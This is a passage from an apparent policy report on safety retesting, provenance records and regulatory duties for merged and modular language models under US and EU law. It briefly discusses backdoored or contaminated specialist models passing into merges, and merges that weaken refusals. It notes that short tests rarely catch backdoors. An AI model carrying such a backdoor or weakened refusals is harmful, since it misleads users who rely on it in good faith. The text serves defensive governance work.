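Testing these 37 configurations would reveal many problems caused by one module, by a pair, or by the absence of a module such as BAR's safety module. It could still miss a problem that appears only when three particular modules run without the others.

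### When to test again

Under the US laws, a developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, so they largely determine when a new report is due. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks continuously, and the European Commission suggests more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. None of these rules sets a clear point for the developer of a small modular system to repeat its tests.

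A change in configuration would be a better trigger for new safety tests than compute. Examples include a new or replaced module, a retrained router, different merge coefficients or fewer active modules. Most such changes will be harmless, so a developer could start with a short test that includes reworded requests, and run a full evaluation only if the results got worse. If a model complies with 10% of 400 harmful requests, chance alone will rarely change the result of a second test by more than about four percentage points. A larger rise would justify the full evaluation, but a smaller one would not prove that the change was safe, since a short test is unlikely to find a backdoor.

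### Recording what went into a model

A developer can only notice that a component has changed if someone recorded the original. The simplest record is a model card that lists the parent models, their licences and the merge coefficients. This takes little work, because MergeKit already reads the parent models and settings from a configuration file that the developer can publish.

A digital signature lets users check that a file has not been changed since its developer signed it, for example during distribution. It does not verify the quality of the contents, and an attacker can sign a contaminated specialist model too. Merging produces new weights, so the parents' signatures do not cover the merged model. The person who merges the models would have to sign the new file and record the parents' hashes, short codes that identify the exact files used.

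In software, a bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. For a merged model, it could list the base model, specialists, datasets, licences and merging tool. If a specialist later turned out to contain a backdoor, users could search these lists for models built from it.

The list's reliability depends on the person who wrote it, but a merge is easier to check than a training run. Anyone who has the parent models and the exact recipe, including any random seed, can repeat the merge and compare the result with the published weights. Further training after the merge makes this check much harder.

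Public records fall well short of this: most models in the Model Atlas census had no documented parent. There seem to be no comparable counts of merged models with signatures or bills of materials, so the case for these measures is based mainly on their use in other software.

EU law does little to improve the records of open models. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training content because, according to the European Commission, an open release does not necessarily reveal the training data. Nor does it necessarily reveal the model's parents, since tracing tests can miss a specialist merged with a small coefficient.

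The exemption also depends on the licence. A model restricted to non-commercial use does not qualify. If one parent has this restriction, the merged model probably cannot qualify either, even if its uploader labels the licence as permissive.

### The case for light duties

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the European Commission defends its high threshold for modifiers as a way to let most developers build on existing models. Both have good reasons for this restraint. Someone who can merge public models can already download them, along with versions that do not refuse harmful requests, so a merge often gives a malicious user little new. Many merges also barely change the base model's abilities. A hobbyist could not summarise training data that the developers of the parent models never disclosed, so full provider duties would effectively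 prohibit many harmless merges.

This argument is weaker for people who use a merged model in good faith, because they might otherwise have used the base model and have no reason to expect weakened refusals or a backdoor. A merge can also combine one parent's skills with another's tendency to comply. For frontier models, both US laws exclude dangerous information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. So a developer covered by these laws could not dismiss such a risk just because a public base model already provides the same information.

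Lighter duties would avoid most of the burden. Answering 400 test requests at 500 tokens each takes a 7-billion-weight model about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly 60 million times fewer than its pretraining, and naming the parent models takes a few lines of text. It seems reasonable to expect anyone who publishes a merge for others to use to run such a test and name the parents. More demanding work, such as adaptive testing of many configurations, is better suited to companies that sell the assembled model or deploy it where mistakes could cause serious harm.
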